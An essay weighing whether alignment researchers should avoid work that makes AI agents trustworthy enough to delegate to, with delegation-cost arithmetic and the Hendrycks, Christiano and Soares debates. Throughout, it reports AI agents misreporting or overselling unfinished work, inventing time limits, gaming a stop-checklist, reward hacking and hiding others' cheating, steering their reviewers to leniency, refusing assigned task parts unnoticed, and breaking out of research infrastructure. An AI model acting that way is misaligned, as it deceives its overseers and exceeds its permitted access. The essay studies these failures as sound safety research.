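# Should alignment researchers avoid work that mainly makes AI agents trustworthy enough to delegate to?

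## How can alignment work let people hand more research to AI?

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that aims to make AI systems try to do what people intend. Some of this work also makes AI agents dependable enough that people give them more work and check it less, a side effect that divides alignment researchers. An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps, editing files, running commands and reading the results before it picks the next step. Coding agents work this way on software, and because much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, they can do part of that research too.

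People who use AI agents seldom watch every step. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers hand off a task, then use the agent's report to decide what to accept and what to look into. When the work runs over several sessions, the next agent starts from the same records. Delegation here means giving an agent a task and relying on the result without redoing or fully checking it.

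Capabilities research and safety research both use these agents. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, for instance by finding a training method that produces a stronger model with the same chips. Safety research lowers the risk of serious harm from AI. The daily work looks similar, since both involve training models, writing evaluation code and working out whether a result is real.

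Suppose an alignment researcher develops a training method that stops coding agents from hiding their failures. A safety team uses the improved agents to build tests of whether a model will sabotage the code it writes. A capabilities team at the same company uses them to try out changes to the next model's training. Both teams get more done because they can read a truthful report instead of digging through logs to learn which experiments really ran. The method works equally well for both teams, and the researcher has no say in how the company uses the hours it frees. The speed-up for the capabilities team is a capabilities externality, meaning an acceleration of AI capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect.

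OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting a shortcut doesn't reduce the model's reward. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Revealing it is still very useful to a team deciding which of an AI's overnight experiments to believe.

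### Skill and trustworthiness

An agent's skill is its ability to do a task, while its trustworthiness is whether it tries to do the task and reports truthfully on how it went. The two are easy to confuse. Paul Christiano distinguished them in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which defines an AI as aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Many alignment researchers still use this definition. He meant it to describe an AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. A human assistant who works hard but misunderstands an instruction is aligned in this sense, and teaching them more would make them more useful without making them more aligned.

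*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes an agent that lacked trustworthiness rather than skill. The essay's author had the agent set up some new machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported the task as done. When the author later found the machines misconfigured and asked about it, the agent could immediately say that the script had failed, so it had left out information it already had. The essay uses the term "overselling" for the wider habit of presenting incomplete or poor work as finished and good.

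Yang and colleagues point out that a coding agent can accurately report that a task is unfinished, or finish a task and describe it wrongly. Models also differ in how candid they are about failed work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on long software projects, found that two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

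In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately. They asked a model a factual question neutrally, several times, to establish what it "believes", and then put it in a situation that rewards saying something else, such as writing a press statement. A model is accurate if its neutral answer matches the facts, and it lies if its answer under pressure contradicts its neutral answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

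The lying rates from the MASK study are out of date. Among the ten models in its main ranking, the most honest lied in 26.6% of cases, whereas *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of an Anthropic system card, reports an honesty rate of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. The negative correlation may well no longer hold either. The study's method still shows that honesty can be measured separately from knowledge, and its suggestion that design choices and fine-tuning affect honesty more than scale does still stands. But MASK tests for falsehoods about facts under social pressure, and a model that does well on it may still write an overly positive report after eight hours of debugging.

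Skill and trustworthiness are hard to separate in practice. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent working on a database with missing tables added code and announced that the tables would now exist, but its routine discarded every piece of SQL because each began with a comment. It is hard to say whether the agent "knew" this, and the question may have no good answer. A habit of claiming only what it had tested would have caught the error, even though a rule against knowingly lying would not. From here on, "trust work" covers both. It means alignment work whose main near-term effect is to let people delegate more to AI agents, because the agents are honest about failures, reliable, and faithful to instructions.

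### What a delegated task costs

A gain in trustworthiness alone can raise the amount of research that gets done, and simple arithmetic shows how. The human hours that a delegated task costs, on average, are

c + (1 − p − q)h + qL

Here c is the time a person spends checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability p, and the person then spends only the checking time. With probability q, it fails but the check misses the failure, which later wastes L hours, for example on a week of experiments built on a broken dataset. With probability 1 − p − q, the check catches the failure and the person does the task by hand, which takes h hours. Delegation saves time when the expected total is less than h.

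As an illustration, suppose a task takes 10 hours by hand, an agent succeeds at it 60% of the time, and an unnoticed failure wastes 30 hours. Suppose also that checking the agent's work takes 3 hours and that q, the probability that the agent fails and nobody notices, is 0.1, so a quarter of its failures go unnoticed. Now suppose that honest reporting by the agent cuts checking to 1 hour and q to 0.01.

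| Human hours per task | Before | With honest reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 3 | 1 |
| Redoing failures that the check catches | 3 | 3.9 |
| Losses from unnoticed failures | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 9 | 5.2 |

Delegating a task that takes 10 hours by hand saves little if it still takes 9 hours of a person's time. At 5.2 hours, the person completes nearly twice as many tasks per hour as by hand, and about 1.7 times as many as with the same agent at 9 hours. The agent still fails on 40% of tasks, and the person spends more time than before redoing work because they find more of the failures. They save time overall because they trust the list of failures and can go straight to them instead of searching everything.

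A more skilled agent could save the same amount of time, but the improvement would have to be large. If checking still took 3 hours and still missed one failure in four, the agent's success rate would have to rise from 60% to about 85% to bring the total down to 5.2 hours.

The assumed fall in q is somewhat generous, since honesty helps only with failures that the agent has noticed. OpenAI found that when its model failed to confess, it was nearly always confused about the instructions or unaware of the mistake. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models repeatedly on 50 software bugs and found that GPT-5 submitted a fix every time but solved the problem 44% of the time. Most of its failures came on bugs where all five attempts looked plausible but none worked, because it misread the problem in the same way each time. The result does not depend on the exact value of q, though.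 With q at 0.044, OpenAI's figure from a quite different set of tasks, the delegated task would take 5.9 hours.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) present a fuller model with the same structure in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. It reduces to the formula above if the agent costs nothing to run and the worker always succeeds on the second try, in which case L is the benefit lost plus the damage done. In their model, the worker also chooses how hard to check. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, so c and q trade off against each other.

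The paper's main result is that small changes in the agent's or the worker's abilities can abruptly switch the best choice between working by hand, delegating with checks and delegating without them. For a given kind of task, the worker's best policy is nearly always to delegate all of it or none of it. The example above is close to one of these switches. If an unnoticed failure lost 45 hours instead of 30, delegating the task would take 10.5 hours before the improvement, including time lost to failures, so nobody would delegate it. After the improvement, it would take about 5.4 hours. Work on trustworthiness can therefore lead people to delegate whole classes of tasks they had been doing themselves, as well as save time on tasks they already delegate.

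All this assumes that people can tell when an agent has become honest. If nobody has reason to believe an honest agent, checking its work still takes 3 hours. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) describes a person who decides whether to delegate based on her beliefs about how accurate the agent is, how closely its aims match hers, and what problems it can reach and solve. Tests that reveal whether an agent is honest therefore count toward delegation as much as training that makes it honest. But trusting an agent too soon can waste time. If the researcher cuts her checking to 1 hour while the agent still hides failures, and q rises to 0.3 as a result, the task takes 11 hours and she would have done better to do it herself.

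### Why "mainly" matters

Most alignment work eventually helps make AI more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human judgements of its outputs. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* describes RLHF as a crucial ingredient in making language models useful. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could suggest a better design for the next one. If alignment researchers ruled out every project that advances capabilities as a side effect, they would have little left to do.

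The forum post *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* argues that both words are too broad to weigh against each other. It suggests asking instead, for each technique, how much effort other people will put into exploiting it for capabilities, and how things would have gone had the researcher not published. For most interpretability work, the answer depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Work that makes agents trustworthy can be exploited much sooner, because it directly lets people delegate more, and any company with a capabilities team can use it as soon as the method works.

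The work mostly benefits safety through the same mechanism that benefits capabilities. In the example of the two teams, both gained because their c and q fell. A researcher cannot keep one gain and drop the other by publishing more selectively or describing the method differently. The remaining question is whether the work is differential, meaning that it advances safety more than capabilities, and people are poor judges of this in their own case. *A note about differential technological development* says that most research defended on those grounds does more harm than good. A commenter adds that the effects are so far in the future that one can argue for either conclusion, and that people will tend to reach the one that favours their own work.

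The dispute is therefore about projects whose main near-term effect is more delegation. One position is that safety researchers should leave such work to AI companies, which have commercial reasons to do it anyway, because extra help mostly brings more powerful AI sooner. The opposing position is that people will have to automate most safety research, and cannot safely do so with agents that oversell their work. A Redwood Research essay acknowledges that fixing these faults has the side effect of advancing AI capabilities and makes AI companies more successful, which its author thinks is generally bad. But AI systems may soon do nearly all safety research and make most decisions about risk, a step known as a handoff, and the author expects a catastrophic outcome if the faults remain by then.

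## How much does distrust of AI agents slow AI research now?

More honest agents speed up research only if people now lose time because they can't trust what agents tell them. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gave a detailed account of such losses, based on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. His account leaves little doubt that researchers lose time to distrust, but later figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that AI research has sped up a great deal anyway.

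### Greenblatt's experience with Claude

When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 large, loosely specified tasks, it regularly left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. According to the Redwood Research essay, it tended to skip the trickier parts, where success was hard to judge at a glance. Its reports listed everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and left out or played down the rest. When he asked it to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" (language models that learn that A is B often fail to infer that B is A), it skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so.

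The same thing happened when Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they covered code that the agent had not changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Greenblatt had to ask directly whether it had done the conversion before it said that it had not.

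Opus 4.5 also stopped tasks early, with excuses such as time limits that did not exist. Greenblatt wrote a checklist for it to complete before stopping and added a script that kept the session open until the agent printed a sentence saying it had done so. The agent sometimes printed the sentence without completing the checklist. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often. Greenblatt attributes most of that improvement to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, because the problem tends to start after an agent has used much of the window.

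Greenblatt saw more reward hacking from Opus 4.6, though he had also begun giving the model tasks that invite it. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing what the task was meant to achieve. On some sets of very hard tasks with no clean automatic score, the model cheated well over half the time. In one project, several agents worked in parallel to raise a score, and Greenblatt asked another agent to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was blatant cheating. The merging agent didn't point this out, although it identified the cheating immediately when he asked. By then he had wasted time merging and tuning the results.

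One remedy is to have a second AI review the first one's work, which gave Greenblatt a reasonable picture of it in simple cases. But agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to more lenient reviews. Misleading write-ups also persuaded reviewers that failed work had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer than runs that had achieved more. Prompts and reviews that he tailored to the problem fixed about 80% of one fault and 50% of another, but they slowed the work. With Opus 4.6, the most thorough version of his checklist did more harm than good.

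In the cost formula for a delegated task, these faults raise both c, the hours a person spends checking, and q, the chance that a failure goes unnoticed. Greenblatt doesn't estimate how many hours he lost. This is also only one expert's experience, which he describes as unusual because he often runs agents unsupervised for long stretches on tasks that are very hard or hard to check. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary software to see these faults much less, and he thought it about 70% likely that they would be greatly reduced within a year.

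Anthropic's own accounts of its models are more favourable. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, calls it the company's best-aligned release so far "on essentially every dimension we can measure". Greenblatt found that the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave a similarly good impression, which did not match his experience. He attributes the difference partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic fitting its models to its own tests, and he suspects that commercial incentives or other biases explain some of the rest. The Mythos Preview card does report one fault that fits his account. When given impossible tasks and clear instructions not to reward-hack, the model still reward-hacked about 20% of the time, much like its predecessors.

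Anthropic also reported that Claude agents had refused parts of an assigned task and that their operators found out only through a manual review three days later, according to a summary on the investment platform Webull.

### What the developers measure

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

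OpenAI's researchers were already delegating heavily by mid-August. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 days. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. But when agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a person intervened at least once in over half of them.

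That figure is close to the one needed, but it doesn't show why people intervened. A researcher might have corrected a mistake, supplied a fact the agent had no access to, or stopped the agent to check its claims. Only the last is clearly a delay caused by distrust.

The figure also probably misses the tasks where distrust slows research most. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. That tends to remove hard-to-check tasks, whose results neither a program nor a quick expert review can reliably judge. Greenblatt had most of his trouble with tasks like these. If confident write-ups misled the classifier, as they misled his reviewers, some of the successes OpenAI counted were failures.

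Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". Campbell (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, that the share was 26%. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Claude had been doing almost none of the work from end to end earlier in the year, and that people still supervise the quarter it now does. The estimate calls for some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also doesn't measure how much people rely on Claude's results. Claude could lead more projects every month while its supervisors checked each one as closely as before.

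Human code review had become a bottleneck inside Anthropic by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slower parts take up more of the total time. If distrust of AI agents slows a company down, some of the delay is probably in code review. But engineers also review code by colleagues they trust, so only part of that delay is due to doubts about Claude.

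The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon to be "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure.

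An agent that fails half the time is useful only to someone who can find the failures cheaply. Rearranging the cost formula shows how cheaply. Delegation saves time when

c + q(L − h) < ph

where p is the chance of success, h the hours the task takes by hand, and L the hours that an unnoticed failure wastes. For a 16-hour task at a 50% success rate, the right-hand side is 8 hours. The table assumes that an unnoticed failure wastes 48 hours.

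| 16-hour task | Chance of an unnoticed failure (q) | Hours left for checking before delegation stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success, half of failures missed | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% success, nearly all failures reported | 0.02 | 7.4 |
| 80% success, half of failures missed | 0.10 | 9.6 |

In the first row, delegation cannot save time because the losses from missed failures use up all 8 hours. An honest agent with the same success rate would leave more than 7 hours for checking, and so would a more reliable agent that was no more honest than the one in the first row.

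METR also reports horizons at an 80% success rate. These are shorter because agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and the gap between the two horizons shows how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer. The gap doesn't show why reliability falls, since an agent that misunderstands a task and one that gives up early both count as failing. Horizons also don't show whether the agent admitted its failures, which in the example determines whether anyone should delegate the task at all.

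### Research has sped up anyway

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

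People were still closely involved in this work. Anthropic's staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI help, not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR also concluded that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So a company can apparently double its pace with agents it doesn't trust to work alone, though it might go faster still with agents it did trust.

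In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because individual gains don't add up to a company-wide acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and because it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

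Suppose, still, that both numbers are right, and that AI makes one part of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. By Amdahl's law, the whole process runs twice as fast if the accelerated part originally took about 55% of the time. The rest then takes up about nine-tenths of the remaining working time. Making the fast part instantaneous would raise the overall speedup only from 2 to 2.2 times, whereas cutting the time spent on the slow part by a third would raise it to about 2.9.

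The slow part includes checking agents' work, waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what to try next, and the polls don't show how much time each takes. The comparison is also loose, because METR's doubling refers to progress in capabilities, which depends on computing power as well as people's time. Still, it suggests that trust work could matter more to a company whose agents are already fast, if checking takes up much of the remaining time.

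METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by reasoning that Mythos came from a much larger training run and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

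According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong. His observations of Claude may still be accurate, but he seems to have overestimated how much the faults he saw and other obstacles would slow research at an AI company.

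One explanation is that the results of much capabilities research are easy to check, a point Greenblatt made in an August interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ryan Greenblatt*). If the goal is to reach a given training loss (a measure of a model's prediction errors) in half the time, a researcher can measure how close an agent has come, so the agent does little damage by overselling its work. METR's benchmarks likewise consist largely of tasks with clear answers, so METR's estimate is least informative about the kinds of work in which Greenblatt found Claude least trustworthy.

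Events since October have not depended on greater trust in agents either. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it judged its models to be below that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed the threshold and is evaluating the implications.

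None of this shows that AI's contribution to AI research sustains itself. That would require each model improvement to speed up research enough to bring the next one at least as quickly, even as easy discoveries run out and without ever more people and chips. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that finding. Human checking could become a bottleneck if agents take over more of the work and people remain responsible for the results.

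### When distrust stops the work

Untrustworthy behaviour by agents can interrupt research as well as take up researchers' time. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs containers, the isolated environments in which its agents train, and later restored it with significant extra restrictions. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some experiments continued on Astra, an unreleased model, but they used most of their computing power to test the new safeguards.

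Distrust therefore stopped nearly all of one kind of work on OpenAI's most important models for two weeks. Better reporting alone would not have prevented this, because the agents had acted outside their limits. Training agents to stay within those limits is also work on making agents trustworthy, and OpenAI would have avoided the delay if it had had an effective method for doing so before July.

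The effect on OpenAI's research as a whole is harder to judge. On August 7 the company restricted Astra again, this time because of evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. This restriction was a response to Astra's possible abilities more than to its behaviour, but OpenAI published figures on what happened next. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had held about a quarter of the total, and that the total shrank by only about 2%.

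Researchers had found other uses for the chips. OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a new high in August, the month of the restrictions, though it notes that its supply of computing power has grown considerably since 2025. A pause on one model therefore slows research by less than the length of the pause suggests. How much less depends on whether researchers learn nearly as much from experiments on weaker models, which OpenAI's data don't cover.

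### Skill or trust?

Greenblatt's anecdotes suggest that asking the agent about its work afterwards is a rough way to tell the two apart. If it immediately reports that the script failed or that one approach was cheating, it could recognise the problem but had not mentioned it. More skill at the task would not obviously have fixed that.

The test is not fully decisive, because asking an agent about problems can prompt it to look harder. In one case, agents built a dataset of questions that each required several linked facts, but the questions revealed one of the intermediate answers. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw, but it noticed the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues. It may have ignored the flaw earlier, or it may not have looked for one until he asked. Greenblatt is unsure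 how much such cases reflect an agent's motives rather than its limits. He also found that asking an agent to look for issues sometimes convinced it that there must be one.

Agents' limited skill certainly restricts delegation too. In his interview with Dwarkesh, Greenblatt said that AIs could already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that such researchers are not very helpful. Agents lacked good researchers' intuition for which experiments and training methods will work, and being perfectly candid would not give it to them. OpenAI's staff still decide what to work on, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what its agents write. This could equally be because agents plan badly or because they plan well but nobody is ready to rely on their plans.

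Agents' improvement over time doesn't separate the two causes either. OpenAI found that agents' success rates on tasks of similar length generally rose between January and July, which could reflect better skills, fewer abandoned tasks or both. People also give agents harder work as they improve, and Greenblatt sees the most misbehaviour on tasks near the limit of what an agent can do. The share of tasks that need intervention could therefore stay the same even as agents become more skilled and more honest.

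A company could better estimate this slowdown by recording how long its researchers spend checking work that turns out to need no correction. Much of that time would be saved if researchers had good reason to believe their agents, but some checking would still be needed because even an honest agent makes mistakes it doesn't notice. OpenAI's count of interventions excludes this time whenever a researcher checks a finished result and accepts it unchanged, and Anthropic's index doesn't measure it at all.

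## Why would a safety researcher refuse to do this work?

Without a measure of how much distrust slows capabilities research, safety researchers can't quantify the harm trust work would do, so their arguments for refusing it are more general. The best-known arguments date from 2022, before AI agents could do much research. They cover any safety work that also advances capabilities, though some of them don't fit trust work well.

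### A rule against capabilities externalities

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside argued that safety researchers should choose projects that leave general capabilities almost unchanged. They used "general capabilities" to mean skills that help with nearly any task, such as reasoning, planning and doing research. They wanted researchers to measure a method's effect on both capabilities and safety, because intuition is a poor guide to either.

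In one of their examples, a safety researcher wants an image classifier to notice when an image is unlike anything in its training data. Classifiers that label ordinary images more accurately also tend to be better at this, so anyone who improves accuracy can claim progress on safety. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted methods that detect unfamiliar images better than the classifier's accuracy would predict. Improving accuracy would not be enough, because on the trend they plotted, even a classifier that never mislabelled an ordinary image would score only about 88% at detecting unfamiliar ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

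In an exchange with Paul Christiano in early 2023, Hendrycks explained why he preferred a rule to weighing the benefits and harms of each project. They were discussing *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, in which OpenAI's chief executive says that capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing". Hendrycks agreed that the underlying goal is to improve safety relative to capabilities, but he thought researchers who aimed at that directly would do worse than those who followed a rule. His reasons were that the effects of a project are uncertain, companies compete hard to build stronger models, and people reason their way to the conclusion that suits them.

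Hendrycks was drawing on a distinction in moral philosophy between what makes an action right and how people should decide what to do. A driver who wants to arrive without an accident will probably do better by keeping to the speed limit than by working out a safe speed for each road. Hendrycks also wanted something that a large field could follow. He said that some alignment teams, without a serious effort to avoid externalities, were already bringing dangerous AI substantially closer.

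*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also argues that a merely plausible case for advancing capabilities isn't enough, because the harms are much greater than they may appear. It rejects, for example, the argument that others would soon do the same work anyway.

Christiano thought the rule would make people give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He proposed subtracting the harm from the benefit:

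value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. Christiano compared two projects that take similar effort. The first yields 1 unit of safety and no acceleration, and the second yields 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration. Hendrycks's rule favours the first. Under Christiano's formula, the second is better whenever 10 − X is greater than 1, so the rule is right only if X exceeds 9. Christiano complained that he had not seen reasonable estimates from people who worry about externalities.

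He also said the rule applied deontology (ethics based on duties and prohibitions) to a case where most of the good arguments for it don't hold. Prohibitions on lying or stealing work partly because people usually know when they are breaking them. But Christiano thought people were using "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, which is too vague to support a prohibition. Hendrycks replied that he meant something narrower and measurable. In image recognition, for instance, accuracy on a standard test predicts performance on many other tasks, and methods that make a classifier harder to fool tend to lower that accuracy.

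The narrower definition meets the objection about vagueness, but it suits trust work badly. Hendrycks and Woodside's list of general capabilities includes "executing clear instructions" and helpfulness, so the rule would count against making agents follow instructions more faithfully. It would allow most work on honesty, because they divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (expressing the right degree of confidence) and honesty, and count only accuracy as a capability. OpenAI's confession training would probably pass, since it rewards the confession only for honesty.

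Yet honesty may be the part of trust work that most increases delegation. In the earlier example of a 10-hour task, honest reporting cut the human time by more than 40%, though a benchmark that counts successes would show no change. Christiano similarly said that confident falsehoods were delaying many uses of AI, so fixing them would be worth a lot commercially.

Hendrycks and Woodside accepted that companies are more likely to deploy systems that seem safe, which could bring the danger closer even if capabilities stayed the same. They thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They also warned that people who worried about every such effect would have to stop discussing the risk, since discussion attracts investment too. Their view that the effect was small was reasonable in 2022, when making a model more trustworthy mainly helped sell it.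 It is harder to defend when a capabilities team is using the model to build the next one.

Christiano's estimate has aged similarly. He guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, or about five weeks over ten years at most. He thought that 10% more people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, because of crowding and progress's heavy dependence on computing power. He called this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case should override.

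Christiano's estimate assumes that safety researchers' work helps capabilities teams only occasionally. Trust work could help them much more, because a method that makes agents trustworthy raises the output of everyone who uses them. Suppose a capabilities team spends 20% of its time checking and redoing agents' work, and a new method halves that. The team then does the same work in 90% of the time, an 11% speed-up. The 20% is invented, and the team would lose some of the gain waiting for experiments to finish, but the true speed-up could be far lower and still exceed 1%. One researcher's responsibility for it depends on how soon the company would have found a similar method itself.

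Hendrycks and Woodside allowed for exceptions to the rule, writing that there might be more reason to advance capabilities if safety research ever became impossible otherwise. Researchers who expect to hand most safety work to AI agents can argue that this has now happened. The rule doesn't give a way to tell whether they are right, and someone who wants to work on making agents trustworthy has an obvious motive for thinking so.

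### Research that cannot be hurried

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in 2022 that a project can advance alignment more than capabilities and still do harm. His argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, and depends on how much of the necessary research people can do in parallel.

In Soares's example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, which can run side by side but don't go faster with more people, so the research takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years leaves only 24, which is too few to finish, even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

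Soares draws his evidence for such long stretches of serial work from the history of science and mathematics. He says fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts until a generation trained in them finds a new way to see the problem. Alignment might have to go through this more than once. He expects theoretical work to be the most serial. Observing how current systems behave is easier to divide up, because many people can do it at once.

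By that standard, most trust work is parallel. One team can study how agents report failed experiments while another trains them not to cheat on tests, and neither has to wait for a deep theory of minds. So if Soares is right, trust work uses up time that theorists need and makes the kind of progress that extra people could have made.

The example depends heavily on the dates. Losing two years would make no difference if AGI were 40 years away, or if it were ten years away and the serial work could never finish. Since nobody knows the date, a researcher has to consider the chance that the lost time matters. Suppose she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The chance of having the necessary 25 years is 62.5%. Bringing every date forward by two years lowers it to 57.5%.

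The project might also help finish the parallel work, which is needed too. Assuming the two chances are independent, it would have to raise the chance of finishing the parallel work by about 9% in relative terms to make up for the two years, for instance from 50% to just over 54%. If the project brought AGI forward by only a month, a relative increase of about a third of one percent would be enough. Soares could therefore be right that serial time is important and still be wrong about a particular project, if its effect on the date is small enough.

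*Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* questions whether time for alignment research is equally useful whenever it comes. Before deep learning, the method used to train the large neural networks behind current AI, researchers could not have done today's experiments on language models. The post argues that if deep learning had arrived later and then developed over a shorter period, alignment researchers would have had less time to study the relevant systems. This is a good reason to be glad that language models arrived early, but a weaker reason to speed up AI development now, because researchers already have capable agents to study and faster progress leaves less time to study them.

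Soares also assumes that the serial work takes a fixed number of years. AI systems might do some of it faster than people. But they would have to be good at the theoretical work he thinks matters most, and people would need a reason to believe the results.

Capabilities research has serial parts too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, resources such as people and AI agents or the means of dividing up and coordinating their work, which include teams of AI agents. The article suggests that resources have usually been the tighter limit, but that coordination could matter much more if automation makes resources grow very quickly. In that case, trustworthy agents would give a capabilities team a lot of extra labour but a smaller gain in speed, which would reduce the harm Soares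 fears. Parts of safety research would presumably run into the same limit.

A researcher who accepts Soares's numbers today expects AGI within ten years and thinks alignment needs 25 years of serial work. She cannot close that gap by turning down projects. She needs something that delays AGI by many years, such as an international agreement to pause. Her reason for avoiding work on making agents trustworthy would be that such work leaves less time to reach an agreement.

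In a later appeal, Soares asked people to stop directly and deliberately pushing the frontier of capabilities. He said the request did not apply to people who do alignment work and "occasionally mournfully" advance capabilities as a side effect, though he would make some of their trade-offs differently. A reader objected that nearly everyone who saw the appeal would place themselves in that group. The same worry about motivated reasoning led Hendrycks to want a rule.

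### Work that needs calendar time

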